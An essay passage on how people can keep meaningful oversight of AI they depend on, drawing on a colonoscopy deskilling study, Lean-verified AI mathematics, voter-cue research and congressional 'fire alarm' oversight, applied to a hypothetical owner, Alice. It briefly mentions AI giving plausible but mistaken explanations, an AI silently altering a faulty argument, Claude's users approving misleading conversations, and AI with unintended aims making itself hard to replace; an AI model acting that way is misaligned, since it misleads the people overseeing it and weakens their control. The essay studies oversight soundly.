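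Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on AI. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warns that other factors may have influenced the result. The researchers compared one period with another, so anything else that changed that winter, such as the doctors' workload, could look like an effect of AI. The doctors might also have kept their skill but searched less carefully out of habit, which is probably easier to correct than a loss of skill.

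Even a real loss of skill could be worth accepting. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their hospital adopted AI, and now find them in 32% with AI and 22.4% without it. If the hospital uses AI for more than 62.5% of its patients, it finds adenomas in more patients than before. But it does worse than before whenever the AI is unavailable, and it can't quickly bring in doctors who never got used to AI.

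If AI caused the fall, it took only a few months to appear in people who were still doing the job. Alice stopped questioning her AI's reports years ago. If it failed, she would probably replace it with another AI rather than run the firm herself, so her lost skill would matter mainly if she had no AI she could trust.

Alice could follow the Polish centres and have her staff do a random part of the work unaided, to see how well they still manage. This works best for tasks the firm repeats many times. With a tenth as many examinations, the Polish study's margin of error would have been about 14 percentage points either way, too wide to detect a fall of 6 points. Alice might learn whether her staff can still price a pump, but mergers are too rare for her to measure how well they judge them.

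### Relying on proofs before following them

Mathematicians now accept some proofs that no human has followed from beginning to end, because a computer has checked them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that in a formal proof, the computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular software for this among mathematicians. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and one about the densest way to pack spheres took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

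On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). One result extended a theorem that the computer scientist Henry Yuen had proved in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed that the new proof was correct before he understood it, because it had reportedly been formalised in Lean, and said he would need some time to digest it.

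In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman believes results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". Lean is a better authority than most because it applies the same rules to every proof, however clever the AI that wrote it. OpenAI withdrew three of its papers over a sign error, and none of them had a Lean proof.

#### Whether the theorem is the one people meant

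Lean guarantees that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but people still have to judge whether the statement "means what you think it means" (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*).

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example of a theorem stated wrongly in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempt to prove it. A mistake that leaves the statement true is harder to catch, because Lean can accept a proof of it. *FaithSieve* (2026) lists several ways that an AI translating mathematics into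 Lean can make such a mistake, including adding a condition and weakening the conclusion.

How much people have to read varies enormously. One of OpenAI's results rules out certain values for the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues note that its Lean statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition, so there is little room for a trick. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

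Readers can also mistake what the proof covers. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. In December, OpenAI's models disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, while the accompanying papers claim there are infinitely many. Someone who knew only that Lean had checked the work could easily assume that it had checked the broader claim too.

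Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the outside check depended on equipment from the company whose work it was testing.

#### A correct result with a wrong explanation

A valid Lean proof is weak evidence that the explanation accompanying it is correct. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked ChatGPT to formalise a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and produced a valid proof. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might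 have thought the original argument was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found milder mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place the written paper gives a stronger estimate than the corresponding Lean code proves. They accept that the theorem is correct and say only that Lean hasn't verified the written proof, not that the proof is wrong.

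Alice could run into the same problem. Her AI might choose a good plan but give her a plausible, mistaken explanation of why it works. If she approved the plan because it passed a reliable check, the mistake would do no harm at first. But she might then use the explanation to decide something else.

Mathematicians want to understand the new results for a similar reason. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers if they understood them, unless people are happy to leave that to AI as well. OpenAI has offered to fund workshops on understanding major AI results, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which OpenAI published later that month, describes the company's manuscripts as a form of "raw research data". OpenAI asked outside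 experts to act as "shepherds" who organise groups to understand them. People can rely on correctly proved results straight away, but they still have to learn what the proofs contain if they want to choose where the subject goes next.

#### Proving that Alice is in control

Alice might ask her AI to prove that none of her 3,000 contracts ends if she replaces the AI. Her lawyer could then check one definition of "ends" instead of reading every contract. But if the definition left out a supplier's right to multiply its prices by ten, the proof would be valid but she would still be trapped. "I control my firm" would be far harder to define, and mathematicians' shared library of trusted definitions has no entry for it. A proof about contracts also covers only their terms, not whether a court will enforce them.

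### Voters who took a cue

In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated measures about insurance. Trial lawyers backed one, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed another, and insurers backed others. The insurance industry spent $60 million, in what was then the most expensive campaign in the state's history, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters Splitting Evenly on Nader’s Prop. 103*. In a poll reported in the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1988), 81% said the commercials had made the issues more confusing.

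Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed voters about what five ballot measures contained and how they had voted on them. On every measure, poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted within 2.5 percentage points of well-informed voters who also knew it. Poorly informed voters who didn't know it differed from those well-informed voters by 8 to 49 points. The gap was largest on Nader's measure, the only one that passed.

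Voters could use the cue without trusting the insurers. Someone who wanted cheaper insurance only had to know that insurers wanted the opposite, and could then vote against whatever the insurers supported. Similarly, if Alice knows that her supplier is pleased about a change to company law, she has learned something about the change without reading it.

Lupia's method made the match look closer than it was. A voter who left a box blank could get credit if it was a box that shouldn't have been ticked. If blanks earn nothing and wrong answers lose a point, the gap for people with the cue grows to between 3 and 8 points, which is still much smaller than the gap for people without it. The survey also tested whether voters knew what the measures contained, but not whether they knew what the measures would do. Matching the votes of well-informed people is a good result only if those people voted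 for what they wanted.

#### When ignorance changes the result

Larry Bartels's 1996 study "Uninformed Votes", which covers the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, had less comforting results. As he explains in *The Irrational Electorate*, he used well-informed voters to estimate how less informed people with similar characteristics would have voted if they had known more. People's actual choices were about halfway between those estimates and a coin toss. For example, if full information would have given someone an 80% chance of voting for a candidate, the actual chance would have been about 65%.

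Individual mistakes might cancel out in a large electorate. Suppose that 101 people each have a 55% chance of voting for the better of two candidates, independently of one another. The majority then picks the better candidate about 84% of the time. But if one false advert persuades a fifth of a large electorate to vote for the worse candidate, and everyone else still has a 55% chance of voting for the better one, the better candidate gets about 44% of the vote and almost certainly loses.

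Bartels found that voters' mistakes didn't fully cancel out. On average, the popular vote differed by three percentage points from what he estimated it would have been with full information, enough to swing a close election. Incumbents in particular did better than they would have with informed voters. Estimates that also allow for turnout are less worrying, because they suggest that more knowledge would mainly bring more people to the polls and strengthen views they already held.

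Voters can also punish leaders for things the leaders didn't do. After shark attacks killed four people in New Jersey in 1916, President Woodrow Wilson lost as much as 10% of his expected vote in the towns where the attacks happened. Being well informed doesn't always help. In 1988 most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, though it had fallen from 13.5% to 4.1%. Bartels notes that people who generally know a lot about politics are often the most prone to this kind of mistake.

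These findings conflict with Lupia's less than they seem to. In the insurance vote, the cue closely matched what many voters cared about, whereas a president is responsible for hundreds of things and no single group's support summarises them. Alice may similarly find a good cue for judging one law or contract, but she will have more trouble finding one for judging whether she still has any real control over her firm.

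### Complaints instead of inspection

People can also control an expert by waiting for someone to complain. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz asked why members of the US Congress seemed to pay so little attention to the agencies they had set up. They distinguished two methods of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators check a sample of an agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, object to them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

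McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms to inspections. Legislators who inspect spend time on decisions that nobody minds and can easily miss the ones that hurt people. With fire alarms, the people affected do most of the searching, and legislators get the credit for helping them. Apparent neglect may therefore be a form of control that takes legislators little effort. Their article explains how Congress behaves more than it measures how well its control works.

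Suppose Alice's AI makes 40,000 decisions a month, ten of them harmful. If she inspects 40 at random, she has about a 1% chance of seeing a harmful one. If each harmful decision hurts a different person, and each person has a 30% chance of complaining to her, she has a 97% chance of hearing about at least one, without having to understand the other 39,990 decisions.

This depends on people noticing the harm and knowing where it came from. A patient whose doctor misses an adenoma goes home reassured, and may find out only years later. Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that could mislead them. In such cases the person in charge can learn almost nothing from silence, or even praise, and can find the problem only by inspection. Alice's customers will complain about a leaking pump, but nobody has a reason to complain about a contract that makes her AI slightly harder to replace.

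### Which protections would work with AI

California's voters could guess what the insurers wanted because insurers make their money from premiums. Alice can find out who sells her AI and how they get paid, which might make her suspicious of cheerful monthly summaries. But an AI may also have aims that its developers never intended, and she can't learn these from the company's accounts. In the models of advice, a known bias harms her much less than one she has to guess at. If she could establish that her AI was intent-aligned, she would know its interests better than any voter knows an insurer's, but this is hard to establish.

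Lupia adds in *Are the State's Voters Up to the Task?* that the groups that advise voters must compete enough, and that voters do better when they can see who funds whom. The insurers and the trial lawyers both stood to lose money if the other side won, so each had a reason to expose the other's faults. An AI that Alice hires as a critic loses nothing if a bad plan goes ahead. She could pay its developer for every fault it finds that she can confirm, which would give the developer a reason to build a critic that is better at finding at least that kind of fault.

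Rival AI systems may share mistakes, just as panels of AI judges may. Millions of people might then get the same bad advice in the same week. Their errors would not cancel out, just as they would not among voters who had all seen the same advert. By contrast, the insurers and the lawyers could both be wrong about insurance but were unlikely to err in the same direction.

Voters can dismiss a government without knowing how to run one, because an opposition is ready to take over. They may do it for bad reasons, as in New Jersey, but the threat still gives leaders a reason to avoid failures that voters will notice. Alice needs a replacement for her AI that is just as ready. The Polish doctors' experience suggests that her staff may not be able to take over, so she would probably need a second AI from another developer. She could let it run a small part of the firm all year and the whole firm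 for one week. If suppliers started to leave during that week, she would learn how dependent she had become without having to read any contracts. If the week went smoothly, she still wouldn't know which of the two systems was serving her interests.
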